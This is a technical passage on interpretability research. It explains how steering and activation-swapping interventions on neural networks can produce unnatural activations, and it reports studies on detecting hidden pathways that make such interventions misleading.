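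Researchers usually answer this objection with a dose-response curve, which plots the intended effect and the side effects against steering strength. If the model uses the direction, the effect should usually appear at moderate strengths, grow steadily, and reverse when the steering is reversed. An effect that appears only once the text breaks down is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. To compare directions fairly, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* chooses strengths that change next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, though those strengths may still disturb the model by different amounts on the task itself.

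A more fundamental objection is that interventions can create activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four activations and a later unit that computes max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄). This unit is 0 for every natural input of both classes, A and B. For one B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is now 0.5, and this is the only reason the network answers A, so the steering works through a route that the network never normally uses.

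Swapping can also produce an unnatural activation, because a value taken from one real input may never occur alongside the rest of the activation from another. The result is still valid if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways, inactive on every ordinary test prompt, to four language models, then intervened on subject–verb agreement and on the choice between "he" and "she". Distance to the nearest natural activation was a poor predictor of whether a successful intervention depended on a hidden pathway, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and at most 0.62 on the agreement task.

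A better test kept the later units within their ranges on natural inputs and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathways pushed individual units outside those ranges, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement, but only for an optimized method that had to avoid the direction the model normally uses. Hidden pathways therefore seem to be a greater risk when researchers search for any intervention that works than when they choose a simple direction in advance. However, the test could have missed pathways whose individual units stayed within their natural ranges.
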